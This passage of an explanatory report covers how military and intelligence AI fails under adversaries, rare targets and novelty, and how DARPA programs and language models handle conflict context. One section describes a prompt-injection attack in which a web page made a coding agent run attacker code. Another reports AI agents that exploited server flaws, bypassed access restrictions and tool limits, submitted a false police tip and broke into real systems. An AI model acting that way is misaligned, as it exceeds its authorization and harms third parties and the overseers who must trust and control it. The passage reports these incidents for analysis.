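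Military researchers saw this problem early. Kott (2018), in *Challenges and Characteristics of Intelligent Autonomy for Internet of Battle Things*, wrote that battlefield systems would have to learn from a few observations, some of them planted by the enemy. Other observations would mislead by accident, such as when an unsuitable action happens to succeed. Pearson, Jolley and Evans (2018), in *A Systems Approach to Achieving the Benefits of Artificial Intelligence in UK Defence*, listed enemy deception and sparse data as open research questions, and added that the enemy might use AI to deceive.

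Finally, AI systems can break because a situation is new. *NovPhy* (2023) reports that DARPA's program on novelty defined it as a situation that violates the stated or unstated assumptions in a system's model of the world. Ted Senator, who managed the program, explained it to MeriTalk with the example of a chess game in which the board grows or the rooks start moving like bishops. Similarly, training a ship detector on more pictures of boats would not prepare it for a militia that starts using uncrewed barges.

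One event can have several of these causes. When militia commanders order their crews to anchor apart to deceive a detector, they also cause a distribution shift. Separating the causes is still useful because their remedies differ. Collecting more winter photographs helps the detector work in winter, but an opponent can adapt to whatever data the engineers collect.

### When a rare target adapts

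If 20 of 2,000 boats at sea are on militia duty, a detector that correctly classifies 95 percent of each group will flag 19 militia boats and 99 of the 1,980 innocent ones. About 16 percent of the boats it flags will therefore be militia boats.

The militia then changes its habits, and the detector catches only 12 of the 20 boats. It still flags the same 99 innocent ones, so the share falls to

12 / (12 + 99) ≈ 11 percent.

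If half of the 2,000 boats were militia, the same loss of detection would hardly affect how far users could trust an alarm. True alarms would fall from 950 to 600 while false alarms stayed at 50, so the share of alarms that were true would fall only from 95 to 92 percent. The loss affects trust more when militia boats are rare, because false alarms already outnumber true ones and the militia's new habits reduce only the true alarms.

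Because militia boats are rare, the change is also hard to see in the detector's overall figures. Its accuracy across all boats falls only from 95 percent to 94.65 percent after the militia adapts. The number of alarms drops from 118 to 111, but the number of false alarms typically varies by about 10 from its average by chance alone. A supervisor who watched only these figures would see nothing wrong, although the militia now gets eight boats past the detector instead of one.

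To retrain the detector, engineers need examples of the new habits, and the best examples are the eight militia boats it missed. Those boats are among the 1,889 that raised no alarm, where only about one in 236 is militia. Lowering the alarm threshold might catch them, but if catching 19 militia boats again meant flagging 10 percent of the innocent ones, only about 9 percent of alarms would be true.

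A detector that never raised an alarm would miss every target, but it would still be right about 99 percent of these boats, and no militia could fool it into doing worse. It would score higher than the real detector on the usual measures of accuracy and robustness, so anyone testing a detector for rare targets has to report missed targets and false alarms separately.

### Training on altered data

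The most direct remedy is to train a model on altered versions of its data. Developers can add fog, blur or glare to photographs so that the model learns to do without details that bad weather would hide. Adversarial training goes further by searching the allowed changes to each training example for one that causes a large error. It then adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the error on that altered version. Repeating this many times lowers the worst-case error, at least for the kinds of change that the search covers.

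If the search takes ten steps per example, and each step needs about as much computing as an ordinary update, training takes roughly eleven times as much computing. The model may also do worse on unaltered inputs, because it learns to ignore cues that are informative but easy to fake. A ship detector that ignores whether boats are tied together is harder to fool by untying them, but it will miss some militia boats that still tie up.

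The protection may also not extend to other kinds of change. DARPA started Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) in 2019 for this reason, because earlier defenses had mostly covered specific attacks that their designers had in mind. According to Pentagon budget documents quoted in DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024), those defenses were brittle because of weak testing and the focus on individual attacks.

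According to DARPA's *GARD*, the program aimed to develop a theory of why models are vulnerable, defenses against broad categories of attack, and more realistic tests. Its researchers built a testbed called Armory. Developers can use it to run a defense against known attacks in a set scenario, then alter the scenario to check that the defense gives repeatable results across a range of attacks (DARPA, 2021). Armory draws on a software library that also covers attempts to copy a model or extract information about its training data. The program also released a dataset for studying how well physical patches fool object detectors in real scenes, and a set of "test dummies", each representing a common idea for a defense.

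In March 2024 Turek announced that DARPA had passed some of GARD's tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, which spreads such technology through the military. The Pentagon had requested $10 million for the program that fiscal year and nothing for the next because the work was ending. Turek called GARD's defenses "state-of-the-art", which compares them with other defenses but doesn't indicate how often attacks still succeed. DARPA's summary of the program lists tools but doesn't include that rate. GARD's clearest achievement is probably the testbed, because it lets outsiders check claims of robustness.

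### Recognizing the unfamiliar

A system can also detect inputs unlike anything in its training data. A typical method scores each input for unfamiliarity and raises a warning when the score passes a threshold. Like any alarm, this method has a trade-off between false alarms and missed threats. It will flag a harmless new type of trawler and miss a militia boat that behaves like an ordinary fishing boat.

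DARPA studied this problem from 2019 to 2023 in its Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON) program. According to *Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025), ten teams built AI agents and six other teams designed unexpected changes to test them. The two groups were kept separate so that nobody could prepare an agent for a particular change. The tests involved playing games such as Monopoly, Minecraft and Angry Birds, and recognizing images and activities. By the end of the program, each agent had to cope with eight types of novelty, including new objects, new behavior by other players and new goals.

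In each trial, an agent started under normal conditions, and at some point the evaluators introduced a change without announcing it. A trial counted as a correct detection only if the agent reported novelty after the change and not before. The evaluators also compared the agent with a baseline, a strong system that made no attempt to adapt. One measure was

reaction performance = agent's performance after the change / baseline's performance before it.

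One measure divided the agent's performance after the rules changed by the baseline's performance before the change. If the baseline won 60 percent of games before the change and the agent won 45 percent afterward, the agent would score 45 / 60, or 0.75. A second measure divided the agent's performance under the new rules by the sum of the agent's and the baseline's under those rules, so 0.5 meant the agent had no advantage. If the agent won 45 percent of games under the new rules and the baseline won 15 percent, the agent would score 45 / (45 + 15), or 0.75.

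*Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021) reports an independent evaluation of how one team's Monopoly agent handled unexpected changes to the game. In each trial, the agent played 100 games against three standard opponents, and a change took effect during one game and remained for the rest. Without any change, the agent won 76 percent of its games. In one group of hard changes, it detected 48 percent of them, compared with 24 percent for the best competing agent, but won only 29 percent of its games, compared with that agent's 43 percent. In another hard group, it detected only 32 percent of the changes but won 82 percent of its games, more than it won under the normal rules.

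Noticing a change and coping with it were therefore largely separate skills, and Holder and colleagues conclude the same about the program as a whole. Some agents did well because their methods never depended on whatever had changed. Describing the kind of novelty it had met also did little to help an agent. In intelligence work, though, a warning is useful even when the machine can't adapt, because a human analyst can take over. An agent can succeed at Monopoly without noticing the new rules, but a ship detector that kept working without noticing a change would leave its users unaware that a militia had changed its tactics.

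The program also found a difference between systems that act and systems that only observe. A game-playing system gets feedback from each move and can experiment, but an image classifier learns whether it was right only if someone supplies the answer. Most systems for detecting gray-zone activity are closer to the classifier, and the answer may arrive months later or never.

SAIL-ON did not produce agents as adaptable as people. Holder and colleagues report that humans still handled novelty better in the physics puzzles of *NovPhy*. The agents in that test predate the strongest models of 2026, so the result is better evidence about the program than about AI today. The firewall made the tests fairer but the results hard for outside reviewers to verify. The evaluators also still had to think of every surprise, whereas the surprises that matter most in a conflict are ones that nobody on either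 team has thought of.

### Abstaining and combining sensors

A system that is unsure can decline to answer and pass the case to a person. For this to work, its confidence has to be calibrated, so that answers it gives with 80 percent confidence are right about 80 percent of the time. How sure it must be to answer alone depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than a human check. If a wrong answer is 20 times as bad, the system should answer alone only when its chance of being wrong is below 1 in 20.

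Calibration can fail without any change to the system. In the example of the 2,000 boats, a well-calibrated detector would assign its alarms an average probability of about 16 percent. After the militia adapts, only 11 percent of the alarms are correct, but the detector has no information about the change and still reports 16 percent. Abstention also has a weakness, because people must spend time on the cases the system declines to judge, and an opponent can exploit this by creating many doubtful cases at once.

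SAIL-ON's military scenario rewarded a form of abstention. *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (2023) describes a scoring system in which an agent received 1 for completing its mission, 0 for failing it, and 0.5 for detecting the novelty and understanding it well enough to justify aborting. With these scores, an agent should continue whenever its chance of success is above 50 percent. Few commanders would accept those odds when failure could mean casualties on their own side. Half a point for aborting was reasonable for a research contest, but in real use someone has to decide how bad a failure would be before setting the threshold at which a system aborts.

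Combining sensors can greatly reduce false alarms. Suppose a camera and a radar each catch 95 percent of militia boats and wrongly flag 5 percent of the others, and their errors are independent. If the system raises an alarm only when both sensors flag a boat, it catches about 18 of the 20 militia boats and flags only 5 innocent ones, so about 78 percent of alarms are true. But an opponent then has to fool only one sensor. If the militia changes its habits and the camera catches only 12 of its boats, the two sensors together catch about 11. Raising an alarm when either sensor flags a boat removes this weakness, but it also flags about 193 innocent boats.

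Errors are also rarely independent. A storm can degrade the camera and the radar on the same night, and two sensors that respond to boats lying close together will both go wrong when the boats spread out. The best additional source is one that fails for different reasons, such as port records alongside a radar, but it also takes the most work to collect and match.

### Testing systems in the field

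Test results go out of date because conditions and opponents change. Retesting a ship detector requires fresh cases with known answers, so somebody has to find out what a sample of boats was doing, including boats that raised no alarm. Retraining can also cause catastrophic forgetting, which Holder and colleagues describe as the tendency of AI systems to lose what they had learned when they learn something new. A detector retrained on boats that anchor apart might stop recognizing rafts, and the militia could then go back to tying its boats together.

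In red-teaming, people play the opponent and try to make a system fail. This can expose weaknesses that the developers never considered, but it can't show that none are left. If a red team tries 60 attacks chosen at random from all possible attacks and every one fails, about 5 percent of all possible attacks could still succeed. Real opponents could succeed more often than that because they don't choose their attacks at random.

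Nobody has published much about how vulnerable military AI is outside the laboratory. DARPA's *SABER*, which summarizes the agency's program on this question, notes that much robustness research has dealt with natural distribution shifts. Researchers have known since at least 2014 that someone who controls a model's input can manipulate its output, but they have usually tested such attacks in far cleaner conditions than a battlefield. The agency concludes that the security risks of AI systems in the field "remain largely unknown".

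DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) describes Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), a 24-month, four-stage program in which red teams repeatedly attack autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft in realistic exercises. The military could deploy these systems within one to three years. Nathaniel Bastian, the Army officer who manages SABER, wants to know how an opponent could combine several kinds of attack to do real harm. Proposals were due in May 2025, so the work should last until at least mid-2027.

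SABER is more realistic than most laboratory research in two ways. The red team has to consider effects on several sensors at once, according to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025). The ground vehicle carries color cameras and a laser scanner, and the aircraft carries color and thermal cameras. DARPA also planned to give the red team varying amounts of information about the system to see how much inside knowledge an attack needs.

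Laboratory findings may overstate the danger of attacks on AI models, because a sticker that fools a model in good light may do nothing in rain or at a distance. But opponents don't always need such refined methods. North Vietnamese troops fooled American sensors with animals and buckets of urine. SABER's tests of vehicles and aircraft will also provide little direct evidence about the systems that matter most in the gray zone, which sort through ship tracks, posts and reports to help an analyst judge what someone is doing.

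### What large models have changed

Large models have made some of these failures less common. Their training data, drawn from a large share of the public internet, covers more kinds of boat, weather and photograph than that of any specialized ship classifier, so fewer scenes are new to them. An analyst can also tell a large model in plain words that the militia has stopped tying its boats together, and the model can use that in its next answer, whereas the detector in the example would need new training data. This helps against an opponent who adapts, provided that someone has noticed the change.

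These models still can't recover information missing from their inputs, so weak evidence about a rare target will produce mostly false alarms. Large models also process enormous amounts of text that anyone can write, which gives an opponent more places to plant false evidence.

Language models have also introduced a new weakness. A model receives its user's instructions and the documents it is working on as text, and it doesn't always keep the two apart. A web page or email can therefore contain a hidden instruction that the model follows as if its user had written it. Constantin (2026), in *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page*, reported that a researcher got a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic to run an attacker's code up to 80 percent of the time. The user only had to ask for a summary of a web page. Anthropic responded that the agent was working as designed.

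An AI assistant for intelligence analysts would spend much of its time reading material that an adversary wrote or could have altered, such as captured files and foreign websites. The safest design prevents the part of the system that reads this material from sending messages, running programs or changing records. An adversary could still distort a summary but could not easily use the assistant against its own network. The drawback is that people have to carry out, or at least approve, every action that follows from the reading.

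### Agents that exceed their task

An agent can also do harm when nobody is attacking it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) described four kinds of action its Claude models had taken on real websites without authorization. The models exploited software flaws to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, worked around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on a web-browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies.

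The Hacker News' *Anthropic Cuts Live Internet Access for Internal AI Tests* (2026) describes three incidents. One model ran commands on a university server after its own tools proved too limited or an outside service was unavailable. Another got around an access restriction while trying to identify the location in a photograph, a routine task in intelligence work. A third, Claude Haiku 4.5, found a police web page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and submitted a false tip claiming to have seen someone in the area. Its instructions prohibited entering personal data or submitting anything destructive.

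Some of these agents were robust by one common measure, because they kept working toward the goal when their tools failed or a restriction blocked them. In terms of the earlier definition, the loss depended only on whether the agent completed its task, not on what it did along the way. Developers who want an agent to respect a restriction have to count bypassing it as a failure, even when the agent completes the task.

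Anthropic called the real-world impact minimal and rated these cases as much less serious than some earlier incidents. The police had marked the false tip as spam. But Anthropic took ten weeks to discover the tip, and the police department called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Such a delay can show that monitoring was too weak to catch a more serious error, even when the error itself had little effect.

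The earlier incidents happened in cybersecurity tests. In four cases covered by Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the open internet, and they broke into real systems. A false assumption does not seem to fully explain this behavior. When researchers edited one transcript to make it clearer that the target was real, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged that real harm was more likely but still took offensive actions. In the models' defense, Anthropic pointed out that they never strayed from the exercise and sometimes tried to stop. It considers such behavior unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks the model to carry out a cyberattack.

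In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately turned on internet access. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The model ran without the safeguards Anthropic puts on its general releases, so this rate can't be applied to everyday use.

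In ordinary use the rates are far lower, but there are far more responses. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an unofficial summary of an Anthropic safety report, puts attempts to get around restrictions at under 0.01 percent of the responses the company monitored, which could still mean nearly 100 attempts per million responses. Newer models may be improving. In one test of coding agents, Claude Mythos Preview behaved destructively 18 to 25 percent of the time, compared with 40 to 48 percent for an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. The test began with part of the model's response already written, so it measures behavior under pressure.

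Searching for such incidents raises the same difficulty as searching for militia boats. Anthropic's first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed one of the four break-ins. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, using a first filter that flagged 9.2 million for review by a Claude model. The wider search found all four break-ins and no other incidents as serious, though it relied on one AI model to recognize misconduct by other models.

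In a gray-zone dispute, an agent's shortcut could have consequences that a false tip in Philadelphia did not. An agent looking for a photograph of a suspected militia boat might get past a foreign port authority's login page. The port's government would see an intrusion from another state's network and have little reason to believe that no official had ordered it. Anthropic responded to its own cases by cutting off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until further notice. An intelligence service could do the same with its agents, but they would then have to use stored copies of shipping records, which may be out of date by the time a boat reaches the reef.

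## What it takes for a machine to read a situation in context

A detector that works in any weather and resists its opponents' tricks can still mislead its users, because the same scene can mean different things in different settings. Context-awareness is the ability to interpret an observation in light of the surrounding situation, history and local norms. Feldman, Dant and Massey (2019) give two examples in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems*: a training exercise between allies can look like war, and a cold war can look like peace. They expect adversaries to exploit any system that misses such differences.

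On warships with the Aegis combat system, people supply much of the context beforehand. According to Feldman and colleagues, a board of officers and senior enlisted crew reviews each upcoming mission and prepares packages of automatic behavior for the captain to activate. That suits a ship with a settled mission, but a gray-zone encounter can change in nature within hours, so a machine would have to work out some of the context itself.

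### Three meanings of context

Suppose a drone's camera shows forty men with rifles in a courtyard in a remote valley. They could be wedding guests, mourners or a militia assembling for a fight.

Context can mean more surrounding data, such as a wider picture, last week's video or a second camera. A wider picture might show cooking pots and decorated cars, or a freshly dug grave. But trucks, food and a crowd of men could appear at all three kinds of gathering, so more data helps only an observer who knows which details to look for.

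Context can also mean a model of how events connect. A funeral follows a death, and mourners usually go on to a burial. A muster often follows a threat or an order, and the men leave together with their weapons. A system with such a model would check for a recent death and watch where the men went next. It could still go wrong if the dead man was a fighter, because the same men might bury him and set out for revenge later that day.

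Finally, context can mean the norms that give an act its meaning. Rifles at a wedding are alarming if guests normally leave their weapons at home, but they reveal very little if men carry rifles to every large gathering and fire into the air at weddings. A neighbor may recognize a wedding that a system with years of video can't.

### What a commander needs to know about a boat

Bryan Clark's argument about suspicious fishing boats in the South China Sea involves all three. He told Defense One that commanders have to watch the "pattern of life" to learn what job each vessel is doing on a given day. If fighting broke out, a commander might not have enough weapons for every target and would need to know which targets mattered. In a smaller confrontation, the commander would want to find the few people with the most influence over it and stop them with as little escalation as possible.

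Clark wants to know the crew's port and daily work, where they live, and where their families are. He thinks the personal data that companies collect for targeted advertising could help. With enough information, a commander could get someone to stop what they were doing by proportionate means instead of "hitting them with a cruise missile".

Clark is right that context matters for choosing a response as well as for identifying a target. A captain who joined the militia for a fuel subsidy might respond to a threat to his fishing license, while a committed officer would not. But many militia crews also fish, so their routine may not reveal what they are doing today, and a crew can leave its phones ashore. Clark's proposal also carries a moral risk because a family's address is as useful for intimidation as for restraint.

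### Turning reports into events

The oldest way to give a computer political context is to turn news reports into records of who did what to whom. Muki and Owolabi (2026), in *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?*, trace this work to the Kansas Event Data System, which identified the actor, action and target in a sentence without fully analyzing its grammar. Later programs coded events using Conflict and Mediation Event Observations (CAMEO), which has 20 main categories ranging from public statements to mass violence.

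To code the sentence "Police fired on villagers on Tuesday," a program looks up "police" in a dictionary of actors and records a government police force. It finds "fired on" in a dictionary of verbs and assigns the code for fighting with small arms. It then records the villagers as civilians and adds the date and place. Once the program has coded millions of sentences, researchers can count how often one group attacked another in any month.

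The record leaves out most of what gave the act its meaning. If a newspaper reported that armed men had gathered in the valley, a program might code this as a show of force by an unidentified armed group. A gathering that everyone recognized as a wedding would probably not make the news, so the data would include the misunderstood gatherings but not the ordinary ones.

The counts also depend on where journalists work. In *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, Nemkova (2026) compared GDELT, which automatically codes news reports with CAMEO, with the Armed Conflict Location and Event Data project (ACLED), whose researchers code events by hand. The comparison covered 22 countries from 2020 to early 2026. Israel had 63.9 English-language articles per violent event or protest, more than 200 times as many as Myanmar, which had 0.29. One event can also produce several rows in GDELT, one for each pair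 of actors and each code, so counting rows greatly overestimates the number of articles.

### Forecasting from coded events

To forecast from such records, researchers count the events in each place and month, fit a statistical model to earlier months and test it on later ones. DARPA began its Integrated Crisis Early Warning System (ICEWS) in 2007 to forecast rebellions, insurgencies and other crises in each country. The Violence Early-Warning System (VIEWS), an academic project, publishes monthly forecasts of deaths in armed conflict for countries and for small squares on a map.

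As with rare militia boats, overall accuracy reveals little here. Researchers often use precision, the share of alarms that are right, and recall, the share of real cases that the system catches. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Nemkova's test had 660 cases, each a month in one country. In 132 of them, deaths rose above 130 percent of their recent level. A forecaster who predicted escalation every time would have a recall of 100 percent and a precision of 20 percent, for an F1 of 0.333. A logistic regression, a simple model that turns a weighted sum into a probability, had an F1 of 0.402. Its inputs were eleven features of recent violence, such as total deaths and whether they were rising, and did not identify the country.

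The regression therefore found a real but weak pattern. Such forecasts can help an agency decide which countries to watch next month, but they are too coarse to help anyone work out what forty men are doing in a courtyard.

### Keeping rival accounts

Analysts can also settle on one explanation too early. DARPA's *Active Interpretation of Disparate Alternatives* describes how analysts working separately drop alternatives for lack of evidence, even when nothing contradicts them. Their combined conclusions can later look like a consensus that never existed. The program of the same name, AIDA, tried to build software that would keep several accounts of the same events.

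Bisk and Chalupsky (2023), in *OPERA*, describe one team's system. Its software first extracted people, places and events from text, speech and images in several languages. It then linked mentions of the same person or event across documents. Given an analyst's question, it joined related events into candidate accounts and ranked them with a method that rewards both a good fit and variety. In its usual form, the method chooses the next account by

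score = λ × fit − (1 − λ) × similarity to the closest account already chosen,

where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the balance. Let λ be 0.5, and suppose the list already contains a muster called by one local commander. A nearly identical account with another commander, with a fit of 0.8 and a similarity of 0.9, would score −0.05. A wedding, with a fit of only 0.5 but a similarity of 0.1, would score 0.20 and take second place.

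For the first phase, the Linguistic Data Consortium, which builds datasets for language research, collected 10,522 web documents about Russia and Ukraine. *AIDA Scenario 1 Evaluation Topic Source Data, Annotation, Assessment* (Tracey, Strassel and colleagues, 2025) describes how annotators in a pilot test judged evidence about the shooting at the Maidan protests in Kyiv. One hypothesis was that Berkut, a police force loyal to the government, had fired on protesters. Annotators treated a report of Berkut attacking protesters as full support and a report of Berkut attacking unnamed victims as partial support. They treated a report of protesters attacking protesters as a contradiction, although both groups could have fired.

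The main test of that phase used "prevailing theories", accounts that experts expected to find in the documents. It measured how well a system recovered known disagreements, but not whether the system could identify the true account or find one the experts had missed.

Bisk and Chalupsky admit that scores in a later test about Venezuela were "quite low", especially for their own team. When asked who had killed a particular man at a 2017 protest, the system joined unrelated deaths and demonstrations into an account that didn't mention him. Errors had built up from step to step. If each of four steps is right 80 percent of the time and their errors are independent, the chain is right only 41 percent of the time.

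A program rule had made this worse. To imitate security restrictions, DARPA withheld most of the original text from the later steps, which received mainly coded elements. After DARPA relaxed the rule, the team built each account from a single document and compared the accounts' wording to find duplicates. Scores rose considerably, and for one question the number of accounts fell from 14, mostly duplicates, to 2. However, an account built from one document repeats that author's version of events.

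AIDA also needed a way to combine confidence in a photograph with confidence in a witness's statement. Boyan Onyshkevych, the program's manager, told a National Academies meeting that DARPA had only begun to explore how to do this.

### Matching events to familiar sequences

Onyshkevych also introduced a DARPA program called Knowledge-directed Artificial Intelligence Reasoning Over Schemas (KAIROS). A schema is a typical pattern of events. In DARPA's example, a trip to the grocery store, the roles include a buyer and a seller, the actions include payment, and a rule says that the cashier scans the items before the customer pays. The Linguistic Data Consortium describes libraries of schemas that list the steps, preconditions and constraints of more complex events.

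A KAIROS system extracts events from documents, finds a schema that fits, fills in the roles and predicts the missing steps. For the courtyard, a funeral schema might contain a death, a gathering, a procession and a burial. If someone in the valley died yesterday and the men begin to walk toward a graveyard, the system can predict a burial. If they climb into trucks and drive toward the district capital, a muster schema fits better.

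DARPA's *Knowledge-directed Artificial Intelligence Reasoning Over Schemas* reports that hand-written schemas didn't scale to real data and that ordinary machine learning needed too many labeled examples. *Learning Event Schema Temporally and Transmodally (LESTAT)* (Freedman, Hedges and Kankanamp, 2024) describes a compromise in which people and language software built the schema library together. According to *KAIROS Schema Learning Complex Event Annotation* (Chen, 2025), the DARPA program's training data included 93 real events labeled in detail. Labeling them took a lot of work, but they cover only a small sample of the ways a conflict can develop.

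Human assessors compared each system's output with a reference sequence. According to the Linguistic Data Consortium, they also judged whether any extra events were plausible, even if no document mentioned them. Plausibility is a reasonable standard for predictions that an analyst will check, but it is dangerous as a standard for facts. Handing out ammunition is a plausible step in a muster, so a system that mistook a wedding for a muster might report that ammunition was handed out there, which could get the guests killed.

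### Detecting norms and their violation

DARPA's Computational Cultural Understanding (CCU) program dealt with norms directly. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested the program's systems. The program ran from 2022 to 2025, according to NIST's *Past Projects*. Its goal was software that would help Americans who speak only English communicate across cultures, roughly as well as a human interpreter who also explains customs (NIST's *DARPA Computational Cultural Understanding (CCU) Program*, 2026).

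The January 2025 test covered Mandarin, Spanish, Russian, Japanese, Korean and Turkish. *Computational Cultural Understanding Program Evaluation Plan for Eval3* (Tong, Fiscus and colleagues, 2024) describes its design. Teams received definitions and examples of some norms. The development data also contained norms that the organizers did not reveal until after the test, so systems had to discover them. Each team could also propose up to five norms of its own.

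For every instance, a system had to report the norm, its place in the conversation, and whether the speaker followed or violated it. It also gave a score,

log [ P(norm present) / P(norm absent) ],

which is above zero when the system thinks the norm is more likely present than absent. The score applied only to the norm's presence, so a system could be almost certain that a rule about apologies was relevant while guessing whether the speaker had broken it.

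Human assessors checked a sample of the results, mainly for precision. Precision suits norms that nobody has already listed, because assessors can judge a reported norm but can't easily count the ones a system missed. But a system that correctly reported three obvious apologies and missed 97 subtle ones would have perfect precision, so Tong and colleagues planned to measure recall too, on a small set that annotators had labeled separately.

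Language models now do well on parts of this task. *CLUE* (Wu, Wu and Goldwasser, 2026) trained a fairly small model, Qwen3.5 with 9 billion parameters, on 2,568 examples from CCU's Mandarin chats. It first showed the model reasoning that quoted the relevant parts of a conversation, then used trial-and-error training that rewarded correct answers and new inferences backed by real quotations. In one chat, the untrained model read an exclamation as anger. The trained model connected it to the speaker's earlier playful use of the same expression and correctly read it as surprise at an extravagant gift.

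The table gives F1 scores in percent, weighted by how common each label is.

| Task | Qwen3.5, 9 billion parameters | Same model after CLUE training | Qwen3.8, 27 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm violations, Mandarin chats | 89 | 98 | 97 |
| Emotions, Mandarin chats | 43 | 65 | 51 |
| Emotions, Japanese conversations | 46 | 66 | 55 |
| Emotions, Chinese television dialogue | 18 | 22 | 23 |
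| Purpose of a remark, Chinese television dialogue | 52 | 47 | 53 |

Training in Mandarin helped the model recognize emotions in Japanese, so it learned something more general than a list of Chinese customs. But it did much worse on Chinese television dialogue than on Chinese chats, which suggests that a new setting can matter more than a new language. The 98 percent result comes from the same kind of chats as the training data, in which people wrote down what they had to say, but a drone's video of a courtyard has no such text.

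### Asking the people who live there

Someone who lives in the valley could probably identify the gathering immediately. Locals often understand customs that outsiders don't, so DARPA started a program called Habitus to collect their knowledge (DARPA's *Enhancing Stability Operations in Under-governed Regions*, 2020).

An earlier exercise for US Africa Command (AFRICOM) shows what can happen without context. AFRICOM's *"Experiment" Designed to Link Civil Info to Better Decisions in Remote Areas* describes the scenario, in which a new well angered the people it was supposed to help because it ended the income of local women who carried water for a living. More satellite images of the village would not have revealed this. DefenceTalk reported that Bart Russell, who managed Habitus, wanted to find the factors that outsiders "don't know to ask about in the first place".

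DARPA's *Habitus* call for proposals asked for ways to turn local knowledge into causal models. In the well example, residents might explain that the well reduces the need for carriers, which reduces women's income, which causes anger. A planner could then use the model to estimate what would happen if the project paid the same women to maintain the well. A KAIROS schema would be less useful for this, because it describes what usually comes next, not what would change if somebody intervened. Another program, described in DARPA's *Causal Exploration*, aimed to let military planners build such models themselves, without the specialists that older tools required.

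DARPA wanted Habitus, which it now lists as complete, to produce a method that would work across regions, adapt as societies changed and sustain itself. These aims conflict to some extent, since the more a model depends on local customs, the less of it will apply elsewhere.

Local people also disagree and have their own interests. The water carriers and the families who can now drink from the well may describe it in opposite ways, and a man with a grudge might describe his rival's wedding as a gathering of fighters. Helping a foreign army can be dangerous, so the people who agree to talk may differ from those who refuse. A model built from their answers needs several independent informants and some way to record where they disagree, much as AIDA tried to do with documents.

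### How language models use context

Large language models combine much of this work. An analyst can put dozens of reports into one input, and the model can relate any passage to any other. The analyst can also add local knowledge as an ordinary sentence, such as "men here bring rifles to weddings". The model keeps the original wording, which AIDA's later steps lacked. But relevant clues may lie far apart, and Wu and colleagues note that a model can give a plausible explanation while missing an earlier remark that changes the meaning.

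When an archive is too large to fit in a model's input, engineers use retrieval-augmented generation. Software divides the documents into passages and converts each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It converts the question the same way, then gives the model the passages whose numbers are most similar. The Next Wave (2025), a US government journal, describes the method as especially important where accuracy and the origin of information are critical, because an analyst can check an answer against its sources. Retrieval can still miss relevant passages. For example, a search for "armed gathering" may not find a passage about the local wedding season, even though it could explain the gathering.

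A model with tools can also look for missing context. It might search a register of deaths, check a calendar of religious holidays and run a statistical forecast before it answers. The analyst then has to check the searches as well as the answer, because a model that searched only for signs of a militia would probably find some.

In 2026, specialized training still made a large difference in how accurately models classified conflict events. Muki and Owolabi had models sort 1,000 events from Nigeria and 1,000 from Cameroon into six categories, such as battles, protests and violence against civilians. Four small general-purpose models got 65 to 79 percent right in Nigeria and 62 to 70 percent in Cameroon. Two models trained on 81,104 African events from the conflict database ACLED got 94 to 97 percent right. The test used short descriptions written by ACLED's own researchers, which are probably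 easier to classify than raw news, and it left out the largest models.

The general-purpose model Gemma mislabeled up to 18 percent of battles as violence against civilians and never made the opposite mistake. Adding a phrase that cast doubt on an actor's legitimacy changed as many as two-thirds of some general-purpose models' answers in Cameroon. Anyone who writes reports for a monitoring system could use such phrases to make an enemy's battles look like crimes. The specialized models rarely changed their answers, but they still treated state forces more favorably than other armed groups.

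Forecasting results were weaker. In Nemkova's test, two older models, Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o, scored 0.374 and 0.333, below the regression's 0.402. Llama predicted escalation in all 210 cases from the seven countries with the least coverage. GPT-4o predicted no escalation in any of the 120 cases from the four countries with the most coverage, so it missed all five escalations that occurred. Nemkova concludes that the models sort countries into violent and peaceful ones and do not really forecast.

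The comparison was uneven because the regression used data on recent deaths, while the models were given only a country's name and a date. But when Nemkova also gave the models three months of event counts, their scores fell to 0.252 and 0.168. They still lacked the death figures, so the result doesn't show how they would do with all the data the regression had.

In *What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?*, Nemkova and Indukuri (2026) gave Llama far more evidence on 310 cases from five countries, including conflict statistics and other models' predictions. Without any self-checking it scored 0.278, and asking it to reflect on its forecast hardly helped. The score rose to 0.379 when the model had to name the kind of uncertainty it faced and then take a matching step, such as comparing conflicting sources or adjusting its expectations for an unfamiliar region. But 65 of the 310 cases were escalations,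 so predicting escalation every time would have scored 0.347. Even in the best version, only about one in four predictions of escalation was correct.

Stronger models can do more than these scores suggest. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) tested leading models on the Middle East war that began in February 2026, after the models' training had ended. At 11 turning points in the first days of the war, the models received only the news available at that time and answered 42 questions in all about what would follow. They often reasoned from military costs and supplies rather than political rhetoric, and some expected escalation before the fighting started. They were less consistent about political signals among many actors, which matter most in the gray zone. The researchers also chose the turning points afterward, whereas an analyst has to recognize one as it happens.

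The evidence is most limited for low-resource languages, which have little text available for training. GDELT contains hardly any local reporting in Burmese, Hausa or Tigrinya, and all six CCU languages are widely written. The West African test measured knowledge of the region's conflicts more than of its languages. A model may translate a Tigrinya sentence correctly but fail to identify how the speaker's neighbors would understand it.

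### Probability before generative AI

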